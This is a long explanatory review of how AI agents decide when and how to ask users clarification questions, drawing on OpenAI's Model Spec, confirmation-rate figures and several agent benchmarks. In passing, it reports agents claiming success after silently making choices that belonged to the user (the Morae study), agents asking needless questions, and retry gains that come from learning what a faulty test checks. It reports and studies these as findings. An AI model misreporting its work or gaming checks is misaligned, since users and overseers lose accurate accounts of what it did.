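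OpenAI doesn't want agents to ask about everything. The company's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) says agents are expected to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling side effects.

OpenAI released the latest version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company says that models need to understand people's intentions well enough to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the new text with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. If a request is ambiguous, the model should cover the possible meanings where it can. It should check with the user if they might not endorse the request on reflection, and otherwise seek clarification or offer a safer alternative as needed.

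Several of the new examples show where OpenAI draws the line. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes these:

- A user wants a marketing plan for a restaurant group they have discussed before. The model should use the names of its three restaurants from earlier conversations without asking which company the user means.
- A user has told the model to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse, then asks for a chocolate cake. The model should ask one short question and place the order if the user confirms. If the user wants cupcakes for their child's class, it should not ask at all.
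- Before booking a business trip to London, the model should propose limits, such as a budget of $4,000 and 24 hours to finish. It must stay within them even if going over would benefit the user.
- A user has authorised the model to pay a supplier's recurring invoices under $5,000 without asking. The model can do so, with an exception concerning the bank details.

In the restaurant example, the agent resolves a reference from memory, and a wrong guess would do little harm because the user will read the plan. For the trip, the agent discusses limits once instead of asking about each booking. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports another example, in which the model helps someone compare job offers. The model can assume that the person still wants predictable hours, as they said earlier, as long as it states the assumption and lets them correct it.

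In another example, a user asks for chicken pad thai from somewhere nearby for under $20, and the model finds an old order confirmation that mentions a severe peanut allergy. OpenAI wants the model to ask whether to add a note to the order, and counts both ordering without a note and silently adding one as mistakes. The basic rule gives the same answer, because an allergic reaction is so much worse than a short delay. Mowshowitz thinks the example is odd, since the dish normally comes with peanuts. He also objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. That criticism seems fair for references, since none of the examples above involves two servers that both fit the user's words, with evidence that only slightly favours one of them.

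The new version also makes controlling side effects a user-level principle, so a user can tell an agent to be less careful about them. It used to be a root-level principle, which nobody can override in a conversation. Mowshowitz regrets the change but reports Claude Opus's assessment that it is unlikely to make a practical difference. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* adds that, according to OpenAI, current models don't yet fully follow the new text.

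Anthropic has a comparable document, a constitution for its Claude models. thezvi contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. Emphasizing character presumably gives the model more discretion over when to ask. Specific rules make it easier for an outsider to judge whether a question was necessary, at least in the cases they cover.

### Confirmation policies and unnecessary requests

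OpenAI has a separate policy on confirmation requests for agents that operate a computer. The GPT-5.6 models follow a platform policy for high-risk actions and another that developers can adjust for their own products. OpenAI puts the policy in the instructions the model receives at the start of a session, so it can change the policy quickly when it finds a problem.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives detailed figures for an older product, which OpenAI trained to request confirmation before actions that affect the outside world, such as buying something or sending an email. In tests, the agent did so in 91.0% of the cases where it should have, and OpenAI considers this an underestimate because of flaws in the test. The rate was 100% for financial transactions and for changes to permissions, and 99.9% for high-stakes messages. On sensitive sites, such as email or bank accounts,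 a feature called Watch Mode paused the agent if the user became inactive or left the conversation.

These figures measure only missed confirmations, so an agent that requested approval for every click would score 100%. To measure unnecessary requests, evaluators would also have to count how often the agent asks for approval before actions that the policy allows without it. Without both counts, it is hard to tell whether a new version has better judgement or is only more cautious.

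OpenAI uses a combined measure of this kind for data loss. In one test, the GPT-5.6 models had to finish a difficult task without overwriting the user's changes, so a model that left everything alone would fail. Earlier models ran with extra prompts telling them to be careful, while OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to manage without them. GPT-5.6 Sol matched GPT-5.5 on the combined measure and did slightly worse on avoiding overwrites alone. This suggests that training can replace much of the cautious prompting, but perhaps not all of it.

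### How much does an interruption cost?

The examples above assume that a question takes two minutes of the user's time, but a realistic figure depends heavily on the situation. Tapping one of two buttons on a phone might take 15 seconds, while someone interrupted during difficult work might lose 15 minutes. The table shows how sure an agent should be before acting without asking, if the user always knows the answer.

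| Cost of a question | Rename a file (L = 20) | Delete a server (L = 500) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 98.75% | 99.95% |
| 2 minutes | 90% | 99.6% |
| 15 minutes | 25% | 97% |

An agent has good reason to ask before deleting something, even if interruptions are very disruptive. Whether it should ask before renaming something depends almost entirely on how much the question disrupts the user, so better data on interruptions would help most with actions like renaming.

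Such data is scarce. LookOut let designers and users set how heavily to penalize an unwanted question. Horvitz measured when people were ready for help by recording how long several users spent on a message before they opened the calendar. They took longer with longer messages, up to a point, and LookOut timed its offers accordingly. These timings help a system choose a better moment to interrupt, but they don't show how many minutes users lose to an interruption. The confirmation figures for ChatGPT agent don't show this either, nor do they show how often the agent stopped in ordinary use.

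The argument for autonomy is that people delegate work to save time. An agent that asks ten questions at two minutes each takes up 20 minutes, which may be longer than doing the task by hand. Many references are easy to resolve with a quick search, and many mistakes are easy to reverse. OpenAI advertised GPT-5.4 in March 2026 partly on needing "less back and forth". In ChatGPT, the model could also show its plan at the start so that the user could correct it while it worked. OpenAI presents this as a way to get a better result without extra turns. It works well if the user is watching, but gives little protection if they are away.

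Advocates of caution can point out that agents are often wrong about p and L, usually in the direction that favours acting. The user may not notice a mistake until it is too late to undo, and the loss may fall on someone who never had a chance to answer, such as a colleague with unsaved work on machine 6. The October Model Spec adds that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces their judgement with its own, even if its guess is good. This matters more for choices about a person's goals than for finding the right file, where the user has usually decided and the agent only needs to find out what they meant.

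Users who receive constant confirmation requests may also start to approve them without reading. Suppose an agent is 98% sure which server to delete and asks the user to confirm. If the user always catches a mistake, the request prevents an average loss of 10 minutes and takes up two minutes of the user's time. If the user catches only one mistake in five, the request prevents an average loss of only two minutes and is no longer worth making. Adding confirmation requests for harmless actions may therefore make the important ones less effective.

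## What should a clarification question say?

People ask each other for clarification all the time, so their habits are a reasonable starting point for agents. Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, recorded informal conversations between friends and relatives in 12 languages. In 48.5 hours of talk, they found 2,053 cases where a listener signalled a problem with what someone had just said, or about one every 1.4 minutes. Three kinds of signal accounted for most of them in every language:

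- An *open request*, such as "Huh?", leaves open what the problem is.
- A *restricted request*, such as "Who?", picks out the part that needs clarifying.
- A *restricted offer*, such as "She had a boy?", proposes an interpretation for the speaker to confirm.

If a user asks for "the report", the equivalents are "What?", "Which report?" and "The March one?"

Listeners tended to use the most specific kind of request they could. The chance of an open request was about 39% in ordinary conditions, but rose to 76–78% when there was noise, people talked over each other, or the listener was busy with something else. If a first attempt didn't solve the problem, the chance of an open request next fell below 20%. Specific requests take more effort from the listener but save the speaker effort. An open request like "Huh?" usually makes the speaker repeat everything, while an offer often needs only a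 "yes".

An agent that reads typed instructions rarely has a good reason to make an open request, because it can first reread the message and search for candidates.

Short questions are also easy to misread. *On the Means for Clarification in Dialogue* (Purver, Ginzburg and Healey, 2001) classified the clarification requests in about 150,000 words of British speech. In 29% of them, the listener just repeated a word or phrase. In one exchange, a speaker mentioned a piece of spunyarn, the listener asked "Spunyarn?" and the speaker replied "Spunyarn, yes", so the listener had to ask what spunyarn was. Similarly, if there are two staging servers, an agent that asks "The staging server?" could easily get a "yes" and still not know which one the user means.

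*Answering Clarification Questions* (Purver, Healey and colleagues, 2003), a follow-up using the same conversations, found that 13% of explicit questions such as "What do you mean?" went unanswered, compared with about 45% of repeated fragments and of requests such as "Pardon?" In many of those cases, the person asking kept talking or the recording was unclear. The difference is smaller if we count only clear cases of no reply, which were about 8% for explicit questions and 17–19% for the other two types.

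People can ask brief clarification questions because they usually ask them straight away. In the 2001 study, over 96% of requests were about something said no more than four sentences earlier. An agent may ask after ten minutes of searching, when the user has moved on to something else and may not know what "Which one?" refers to.

### What to include

An agent's question should make sense to someone who has forgotten the details of the task. The agent should say where it searched, what it found, how the candidates differ, and what it will do after the user answers. If the user knows where the agent searched, they can notice that the right object was somewhere it didn't look. They also need to know what the agent will do next, because their answer authorises it.

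The table applies this to three earlier examples, with invented details.

| Situation | Weak question | Better question |
|---|---|---|
| Several matches for "restart the staging server" | "Which server do you mean?" | "I found two staging servers in your company account: staging-eu, which you updated today, and staging-us, last updated in March. Which should I restart? Anyone using it will be disconnected for about a minute." |
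| No match for "forward the email from the dentist" | "I couldn't find it. Can you give me more details?" | "I searched every folder of your work mailbox for messages from a dentist and found none. Could it be in your personal account, or have come from your insurer? I'll show you the email before I forward it." |
| Near match for "delete machines 1, 2 and 3" | "Shall I delete the three machines?" | "I couldn't find machines 1, 2 and 3 in the test namespace. It does contain machines 5, 6 and 7, but you haven't asked me to delete those. Which namespace should I check? I haven't deleted anything." |

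The weak question in the last row is the most dangerous because it doesn't name the machines the agent would delete. The better version mentions the similar machines but doesn't make deleting them the easy answer.

In other cases, the agent should offer the near match. In one task from Chen and colleagues, a user asks for the ticket for their flight to Tokyo last weekend, but the flight is this weekend. An agent that finds the later ticket should mention its date and ask if that is the one. In the sample question for this task, the agent says only that it couldn't find the email. The simulated user then corrects the date, but a real user might insist that the email is there.

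A busy user may skim a long question. In the conversations that Dingemanse and colleagues studied, the request for clarification and the reply together were on average about as long as the remark they clarified, whereas a four-part question alone is much longer than "restart the staging server". The agent can leave out where it searched if the user already knows, and the consequences if they are obvious. It should nearly always say how the candidates differ. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) gives an example in which the user only restated the original query when asked for more context, but supplied the missing date when asked which period they meant.

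### Four kinds of bad question

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AmbiBench*, a test of agents that operate phones, count four kinds of question as invalid. They make a useful checklist:

- *Repetitive* questions ask for something the user has already said.
- *Out-of-scope* questions ask about details that don't matter to the user and that the agent should decide.
- *Context-missing* questions demand a choice without giving the options, such as "Which one would you like to select?"
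- *Trivial* questions ask for approval of routine steps, such as "Should I click the confirm button?"

An agent can check a question for repetition by rereading the conversation, but scope is harder to judge. Sun and colleagues score questions against a full list of what the user wants, which a working agent doesn't have. In one of their examples, the user wants a Coke without ice, so a question about ice would be in scope, but another user might find the same question irritating.

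The rule about trivial questions needs care. If clicking the confirm button pays for an order, the agent may well need approval, but it should ask about the payment rather than the button.

Some of the sample questions in AppWorld-UL arguably fail this checklist. In one task, the agent says that Spotify has two artists called Lucas and asks "Which one do you want me to follow?" without giving their surnames. The simulated user can answer because it has a prepared reply, but a real user would probably have to look the artists up.

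### Choosing a question by information gain

Listing every option isn't always practical. A flight search may return dozens, so the agent has to choose a feature to ask about, such as departure time. The agent can compare questions by *information gain*, which is how much the answer is expected to reduce the entropy, or uncertainty, about which option the user means.

Suppose a user asks an agent to send "the report" and it finds four equally likely files: a budget and a forecast, each as a PDF and a spreadsheet. The entropy is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If the agent asks "Is it the budget PDF?", there is a one in four chance of a "yes", which leaves no uncertainty. Otherwise three files remain, with an entropy of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The average remaining entropy is 0.75 × 1.58, or 1.19 bits, so the agent gains an average of 0.81 bits by asking.

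| Question | Average uncertainty left | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| "Is it the budget PDF?" | 1.19 bits | 0.81 bits |
| "Is it a PDF?" | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| "Which of these four is it?" | 0 bits | 2 bits |

When the candidates are equally likely, the best yes-or-no question splits them in half. If the agent has a good guess, asking about that guess can be more informative. For example, if the budget PDF has a 70% chance of being right and the other three candidates have 10% each, asking about it by name gains 0.88 bits, while "Is it a PDF?" gains only 0.72. This is a good reason to offer a specific reading, as people often do. Listing all four candidates gains the most, at 1.36 bits, but the list takes longer to read.

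These figures assume that the user knows the answer. "Did you last save it after 2:32 pm?" might split the files perfectly, but few people could answer it. If users know the answer with probability r, regardless of which file they want, the gain is multiplied by r. Asking users to choose from four unfamiliar file identifiers gains 0.6 bits on average if they can answer 30% of the time. "Budget or forecast?" separates the files less completely, but gains 0.95 bits if users can answer it 95% of the time. *Asking What Matters* (2026) similarly concludes that questions about software tasks have to be both relevant and answerable.

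Information gain also ignores what a mistake would cost, so a question that separates two identical copies would still score well.

### Comparing the candidates first

To find a feature that splits the candidates, an agent has to compare them. Kwon, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ProCompNav*, tested this with a simulated robot that has to find a particular object in an unfamiliar building. The user says only something like "Find the cabinet", and there are several cabinets. The method works as follows:

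1. The robot explores until it has found at least five candidates or run through most of its allotted steps. A model describes each candidate from several angles.
2. The system picks two candidates that closely resemble each other and looks for a feature that they share and the rest lack.
3. It asks the user a yes-or-no question about that feature and removes the candidates that don't fit the answer.
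4. It repeats this until one candidate is left, with a limit of four questions.

The feature doesn't have to be unique to the target. In a search for a dresser, "Is there a red box nearby?" ruled out three dressers at once, and "Is there a TV on top?" identified the right one.

Kwon and colleagues compared this with other ways of choosing questions in 831 searches. A model that could see a picture of the target played the user.

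| How the robot chose its questions | Targets reached | Questions per search | Length of answers per search (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open questions, judging each object as it was found | 10.5% | 1.2 | 109.5 |
| Open questions about each candidate, after collecting them | 17.5% | 4.1 | 460.2 |
| Yes-or-no questions about each candidate | 17.2% | 4.3 | 7.5 |
| Yes-or-no questions, without looking at the candidates | 14.1% | 3.0 | 5.7 |
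| Yes-or-no questions based on one candidate at a time | 19.6% | 2.7 | 5.2 |
| Yes-or-no questions based on comparing candidates | 23.7% | 2.2 | 4.2 |

The second and third rows show that switching to yes-or-no questions made the answers much shorter but didn't help the robot find more targets. The last two rows suggest that comparing the candidates helped the robot find more targets with fewer questions.

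The robot still failed in more than three-quarters of the searches. In 436 of the 634 failures, the target was never among the candidates, so no question about the others could have helped. In another 134, the robot had the target but ruled it out after an answer, and it has no way to bring back a target ruled out by mistake. Kwon and colleagues used a second model to look for the reasons. In just over half of these 134 cases, the description of a candidate was wrong or left something out. In about a quarter, the two models disagreed about the answer, for example on whether a shade counted as light brown.

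Wrong answers lowered the robot's success rate more than missing ones. When the researchers reversed 20% of the answers, the robot reached 17.1% of targets. When they replaced 20% with "I don't know", it reached 21.2%, because it could ask about another feature. Agents should therefore make it easy for users to say they aren't sure.

Kwon and colleagues also tested the questions on 20 people, all of whom preferred yes-or-no questions. These took a median of 2.7 seconds to answer, compared with 9.3 seconds for open ones. In a second study, 14 of 20 participants preferred getting the questions all at once to having them spread over the task. The participants were volunteers in their twenties or thirties, recruited through colleagues and acquaintances, with no stake in the result. Most of their typed answers were three words or fewer, so yes-or-no questions save less effort than the simulated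 user's long replies suggest.

### Rewarding informative questions

Kwon and colleagues' method needs a set of candidates that it can describe. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, instead trained a small language model to write questions for agents doing customer service tasks. After each tool call, this *clarifier* reads the conversation and decides whether to ask the user something. Its reward for a question is

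R = (1/L) × [log P(G | x, Q, A) − log P(G | x)].

G is the user's true goal, L is the length of its description in tokens, x is the conversation so far, and Q and A are the question and answer. P is the probability that the model gives to the true goal. The reward is positive if the exchange raises this probability and negative if it lowers it. Not asking earns zero, so the model is better off not asking when a question would only distract. In the file example, an answer that raises the probability of the right file from 25% to 100% would score 2 bits before dividing by L.

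The simulated user used in training gave information only in response to specific, relevant questions. If it had revealed the whole goal whenever the clarifier asked for more details, vague questions would have earned high rewards.

Deng and colleagues trained the clarifier on retail tasks and tested it with five different agents on 115 other retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The average success rate was 23.6% without questions and 27.3% with the clarifier, which asked 1.2 questions per task. A larger model without this training asked 2.6 questions per task, and the success rate was 23.0%.

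The choice of reward mattered. With one of the agents, a clarifier trained on a model's judgments of question quality did as well on retail tasks as the one trained on information gain, at 18.3%. On airline tasks it got 8.0%, compared with 17.3% for the clarifier trained on information gain and 14.3% without questions. There were only 50 airline tasks, so the three-point gain over asking no questions is one or two tasks, but the drop to 8.0% is harder to attribute to chance.

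As the researchers let the clarifier ask more questions, average success rose from about 15% to over 21%, then levelled off or fell. One agent completed only 18% of tasks even when it had the user's full intent from the start, so perfect questions might not have helped it much. The training also requires the user's true goal, which developers rarely have for real conversations.

### Using the answer

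Chen and colleagues list three errors that agents made when asking for clarification in AppWorld-UL, though they don't report how common each one is. Some agents asked for help so vaguely that the user couldn't tell what the problem was. Some got a useful answer but then forgot an earlier requirement. Others asked several questions at once and lost track of which answer belonged to which question.

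One task has traps for all three. The simulated user wants to return a recent Amazon order by USPS and tells the agent to check before returning anything gift-wrapped. There are several recent orders. If the agent asks which to return, the user says the last 32, but the account has fewer than that. An agent that takes this to mean "all of them" will return things the user wants to keep. If the agent points out that there are fewer than 32 orders, the user corrects the number to four.

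The agent still has to use USPS and ask about the gift-wrapped items. These are a pair of hiking socks, which the user wants to keep, and a ukulele, which can go back. If the agent asks about both in one message and the user replies "keep the first one", the agent has to remember which item it listed first.

Several steps would prevent most of these errors:

1. *Tie the answer to an identifier.* The agent should record the identifier of each option when it sends the question. "The second one" then refers to the list the user saw, even if the order has changed since. Numbering the questions helps when there are several.
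2. *Check the environment again.* The chosen server may have disappeared, or a colleague may have started using it, while the agent was waiting.
3. *Reread the original instruction.* The answer adds to the instruction and usually doesn't replace it. A user who picks a server hasn't withdrawn an earlier request to wait until midnight.
4. *Report an answer that fits nothing.* The agent should say what it found and ask something narrower, such as "Your account has nine orders. How many of the most recent ones should I return?" If the user rejects every option, the agent should search again, as Kwon and colleagues' robot does.

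The third step matters more because users may not catch the mistake themselves. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as buying a smart lock. Each person received three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement stated in the task. Half of the people answered two clarification questions before each recommendation.

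Participants who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time checking the recommendations and more often accepted them unchanged, including the faulty ones. They were more likely to accept an error if it concerned a part of the decision they had answered a question about. With the smart lock, for example, one question was whether the participant would install it personally or have someone else do it. A recommendation could match that preference and still miss the one-week installation deadline.

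The participants judged advice in made-up scenarios, so they may have been less careful than people spending their own money. Even so, an agent shouldn't treat a user's satisfaction as evidence that it got everything right. The agent should name the exact target and any requirements that still apply before it does something that is hard to undo, for example "I'll restart staging-us at midnight, as you asked."

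### When nobody replies

In Purver and colleagues' recordings, 94% of the answers came in the next sentence, so a speaker soon notices when no answer is coming. But an agent's user might be in a meeting or asleep, and the agent often can't tell whether they have seen the message, so it shouldn't take silence as a "yes".

Before sending the question, the agent should decide what it will do if it gets no answer, and include that in the message. For the two staging servers, it could write "If I don't hear from you, I'll leave both running." If a wrong choice would be harmless and easy to reverse, it could say which option it will take and when. If it sends a reminder, it should make the question easier to answer, perhaps by offering its best guess along with the alternatives.

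An agent should check a late reply as carefully as a quick one. If the user replies "the European one" the next morning, but a colleague restarted that server overnight, the agent should tell the user and ask whether they still want another restart.

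## Do clarification questions reduce errors in GUI agents?

Clarification questions help GUI agents, and the effect can be large because agents ask so few unprompted. The clearest evidence comes from iPrefBench, an October 2026 test on a simulated iPhone. When Ning and colleagues made agents ask questions before starting work, the agents completed more tasks but also asked about many things they could have worked out or didn't need to know.

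The test has 130 tasks across 26 apps on the phone of one fictional user, Jordan Avery. The agent receives a log of 3,051 past events, such as bank transfers, workouts and messages. Ning and colleagues labelled a missing detail *inferable* if the agent can work it out from the log and *ask-only* if only the simulated user can supply it. The average task has 1.98 inferable details and 0.89 ask-only ones, and 54 tasks have no ask-only details.

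They score the agent's questions in two ways:

- *Asking recall* is the number of ask-only details the agent asked for, divided by the number of ask-only details in all the tasks.
- *Asking precision* is the number of ask-only details the agent asked for, divided by everything it asked for, including repeats.

In the earlier example, "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", an agent that asks for the restaurant, time and party size has 100% recall but only 67% precision, because it could have inferred the restaurant.

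| Agent | Required actions completed | Tasks completed | Asking recall | Asking precision | Ask calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.6% | 47.7% | 44.2% | 65.8% | 0.35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83.1% | 39.2% | 25.7% | 60.4% | 0.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.6% | 36.2% | 23.9% | 77.1% | 0.20 |
| Kimi K3 | 85.8% | 36.2% | 15.9% | 75.0% | 0.15 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 77.6% | 31.5% | 25.7% | 60.4% | 0.26 |
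| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79.6% | 30.0% | 10.6% | 70.6% | 0.08 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 77.5% | 26.2% | 21.2% | 70.6% | 0.21 |

A required action is a step such as making a restaurant booking, regardless of the restaurant or time. To complete the task, the agent must also get all of the user's choices right. Claude Opus 5 was right on 76.3% of the choices it could infer, but on just 51.3% of those it could learn only by asking the user.

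Nearly all of the questions were specific and answerable, so their wording was rarely the problem. The main flaw was that Gemini 3.7 Flash sometimes didn't list options that were visible on the screen.

An agent that asks might do better because it has the missing information, because it has a way to ask for it, or because someone told it to ask. These causes are easy to confuse, and each study below varies a different one.

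### Making the agent ask first

All the agents in the table had an ask action and a prompt that encouraged them to use it. Ning and colleagues then gave two of them a separate clarification phase. Before its first action, the model read the task and the log, listed the details it couldn't settle, and wrote a question about each.

| | Claude Sonnet 5, usual prompt | Claude Sonnet 5, with clarification phase | Qwen3.8-27B, usual prompt | Qwen3.8-27B, with clarification phase |
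|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 53.8% | 26.2% | 35.4% |
| Ask-only choices correct | 41.5% | 82.0% | 29.4% | 65.0% |
| Inferable choices correct | 74.2% | 73.9% | 62.1% | 66.0% |
| Asking recall | 25.7% | 85.0% | 21.2% | 69.0% |
| Asking precision | 60.4% | 42.5% | 70.6% | 60.9% |
| Ask calls per task | 0.24 | 1.37 | 0.21 | 0.84 |

Sonnet completed 19 more tasks and Qwen 12 more. Nearly all of Sonnet's improvement was on ask-only choices, while its score on inferable ones barely changed. This suggests that the improvement came from the user's answers rather than the model's extra thinking time.

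Sonnet made 1.13 more ask calls per task and completed 14.6 percentage points more tasks, so each extra success took about eight extra calls (1.13 ÷ 0.146). Qwen needed about seven (0.63 ÷ 0.092). If a question takes two minutes of the user's time, as in the earlier examples, an extra success takes about 15 minutes of it. If a question takes 15 seconds, an extra success takes about two minutes, which is worth spending to book a flight on the right dates but perhaps not to make a playlist.

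Many of the extra questions were unnecessary. The recall and precision figures imply that Sonnet's unnecessary requests rose from about 0.15 to about one per task, while Qwen's rose from 0.08 to 0.4. Qwen asked for fewer of the details it needed, but it would also have annoyed users less.

Even with the clarification phase, Sonnet failed 46% of the tasks. Questions can't help much when an agent confidently misreads a habit in the log, as with the user who had switched from running to cycling. Sonnet also simulated the user and judged the results, although a second judge gave similar scores and human reviewers approved 86 of the 89 simulated replies they checked.

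Giving agents more of the user's history had a mixed effect. Qwen got about 35% of the inferable choices right with no history and 63% with the 50 events most relevant to the task. The full log didn't improve on that. As the agents saw more history, they asked fewer questions, and a larger share of those questions were necessary. But Qwen's asking recall fell from 33.6% to 21.2%, so it also dropped questions it should have asked. A long record of past behaviour may make a guess look better supported than it is. For example, someone who books tables for two nearly every week might still want a table for three tomorrow.

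### Taking away the ask action

AmbiBench (February 2026) provides the most dramatic result in this area, and the easiest to misread. Sun and colleagues wrote 240 tasks for 25 apps and ran them on Android devices, with GPT-5 playing the user. They first decided what the user wanted, then wrote instructions at different levels of clarity:

| Level | What the instruction contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
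| Detailed | Everything the user wants, plus the steps in the app | Open the menu, search for the meal, choose the drink, then remove the ice |
| Standard | Everything the user wants | A Filet-O-Fish Meal with a medium Coke Zero and no ice |
| Incomplete | The main item, without some of the details | "Order a Filet-O-Fish Meal in the McDonald's app" |
| Ambiguous | A broad category | "Order a hamburger meal" |

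The agent needs information from the user in 108 of the tasks. The missing details differ from the app's defaults, as they do on the simulated iPhone.

AutoGLM, an agent with no action for asking questions, completed 65.2% of the detailed tasks and none of the ambiguous ones. Fairy, an agent that can ask questions, completed 26.2% of the tasks with incomplete instructions when running on GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash. The two agents use different models and read the screen in different ways, so this comparison doesn't show how much the questions contributed.

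Sun and colleagues reran the tasks with incomplete instructions that Fairy had completed, this time without letting it ask questions. Its success rate fell from 100% to 0%, and it met only 23.8% of the user's individual requirements. They conclude that agents need to interact with users when instructions are incomplete.

The drop is real, but the choice of tasks makes it look much larger than the overall effect. The comparison included only tasks that Fairy had already completed with questions available, so its success rate with questions had to be 100%. Fairy might have failed some of those tasks on a second run even with questions, since agents often succeed at a task once and fail it the next time. The default rule also made a lucky guess unlikely. Across all the tasks with incomplete instructions, Fairy succeeded 26.2% of the time with questions, so removing them can't have lowered its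 success rate by more than 26.2 percentage points.

Agents with an ask action didn't always use it well. Qwen3-VL-8B obtained only 2.4% of the missing information, UI-TARS-7B 12.0% and Fairy 17.7%. Most of these agents' questions were valid by Sun and colleagues' rules, so asking too little was again a bigger problem than asking badly. Several of the models are old or small. Four of the seven agent set-ups use GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. Three use it as the planner or sole model, and one combines it with UI-TARS.

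*MobileWorld* (Kong, Zhang et al., 2025) tested somewhat newer models on 201 phone tasks, including 45 whose instructions omit an essential detail. For each of these 45, annotators wrote a complete instruction, removed a detail and checked that the phone didn't contain it. For example, the user asks the agent to email "Kevin", but no app on the phone has Kevin's address. The table compares these tasks with ordinary ones whose instructions are complete.

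| Model | Complete instructions | Missing detail | Questions per task with a missing detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.0% | 62.2% | 1.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.8% | 37.8% | 0.76 |
| Doubao-1.5-UI-TARS | 26.3% | 32.4% | 1.22 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.6% | 24.4% | 0.36 |
| GELab-Zero-4B | 16.1% | 6.7% | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 11.9% | 6.7% | 0.00 |

Gemini 3 Pro did best on complete instructions, but it asked about a third as many questions as GPT-5 and completed far fewer of the tasks with a missing detail. This fits the idea that asking questions helps agents complete such tasks, but the models also differ in other ways. Doubao, for example, asked slightly more questions than GPT-5 but completed about half as many of the tasks with a missing detail.

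Kong and colleagues designed the 45 tasks to be impossible without asking. But Qwen3-VL-32B completed three of them without asking anything, so a few must have been solvable by guessing or some other way. The researchers didn't test any model with its ask action switched off, and they left out agents without one, so the results don't show how much being able to ask helps.

### Giving the agent the information

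Another approach is to add the missing information to the instruction and measure how much the agent improves. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, did this with 361 desktop tasks from the OSWorld benchmark. GPT-5 rewrote each instruction to include any detail that the scoring program checked but the original left unclear, such as an exact file name. The researchers corrected by hand 20 rewrites that had made the task impossible and five that had made it too easy.

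Each agent tried every task three times, which shows whether it can repeat a success. The researchers also let agents retry a failed task up to five times. In one version, the agent learned only that it had failed, and in the other, a simulated user explained what was wrong. Each cell in the table gives the average success rate, followed by the share of tasks the agent completed on all three runs.

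| Model | Original instruction | Clarified instruction | Retries, told only of failure | Retries with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% / 45.4% | 68.1% / 57.6% | 64.5% / 55.7% | 73.0% / 63.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% / 61.2% | 73.1% / 67.3% | 73.2% / 66.8% | 77.4% / 70.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.8% / 35.7% | 55.5% / 38.2% | 62.3% / 49.6% | 72.7% / 63.4% |

Clearer instructions raised average success by 10.5 percentage points for GPT-5, but by only 2.9 for Claude and 4.7 for Kimi. Feedback after a failure raised success by a further 4 to 10 points compared with retrying without it. These gains come from the information itself, since the agents didn't have to notice that anything was missing or decide what to ask.

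Some of the feedback clarified expressions that a person could easily have misread too. One user asked for a note saying "APP" on a slide, and Kimi added a comment, but the test required speaker notes. Another asked for Times New Roman as "the default font", and GPT-5 changed the default for the open document instead of the whole program.

In other cases, the feedback matched the scoring program more closely than it matched the user's words. When a user asked to turn off "Dim screen when inactive", Claude turned off the setting that dims the screen. The test checked a different setting, which controls how long the computer waits before it counts as inactive, and the simulated user told Claude to change that one. In another task, the user wanted five addresses, but a faulty scoring program accepted only three. The instruction was rewritten to ask for three, and the success rate rose from 0%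 to 100%. Some of the improvement therefore comes from telling agents what the test checks, which isn't always what the user wants.

Retrying is also only safe if the failed first attempt does no harm. An agent can easily fix a slide with the wrong kind of note, but it may not be able to restore a deleted server.

Subtracting Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues' gains from those on the simulated iPhone wouldn't show how much being told to ask helps on its own, because the tasks and models differ. The OSWorld instructions were also meant to be complete, so less information was missing from them.

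### Pausing when a choice comes up

A question asked before the agent starts can cover only the choices the agent can foresee. Others appear partway through the task, such as when a search returns three products at the same price. In *Morae*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) built an agent that looks for these choices as it works and tested it with people who are blind or have low vision. These users have an additional reason to want questions, because they may not be able to see the options the agent passed over.

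Peng and colleagues first gave four people an ordinary web agent for a week and collected 576 requests that it could carry out. In 182 of these (32%), the agent reported success after making a choice it should have left to the user. The user had omitted something necessary in 107 cases, and several options fitted the request in the other 75. When the researchers went through examples with the participants, they found that in 95% of these situations the person hadn't realised there was a choice. Four people are a small sample, but these were requests they wanted to make, which is rare in this research.

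Suppose a user asks Morae to add the cheapest sweetened sparkling water to the basket. At each step, the agent writes itself questions about what might be ambiguous and answers them from the request, the screen and its past actions. It first takes the steps needed to compare the options, in this case searching and sorting by price. If several drinks share the lowest price, it collects details such as flavour and rating, then pauses and shows the user the options. If only one drink fits, it continues without pausing.

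Peng and colleagues compared Morae with simpler versions of itself and with Operator, OpenAI's web agent at the time, on 256 of the collected tasks. Half of the tasks required the agent to pause at exactly the right step, and the rest required it to finish without stopping.

| Method | Stopped at the right step | Finished tasks that needed no pause |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to pause when a choice is unclear, with three examples | 18.0% | 33.1% |
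| Questions to itself at the first step only | 32.3% | 25.0% |
| New questions to itself at every step | 41.1% | 27.9% |
| Operator | 50.8% | 55.5% |
| Morae | 65.6% | 44.8% |

Telling the agent to pause had very little effect on its own. Similarly, agents on the simulated iPhone were instructed to ask in the usual prompt, but mostly didn't. A routine that makes the agent check for open choices seems to work better than an instruction alone.

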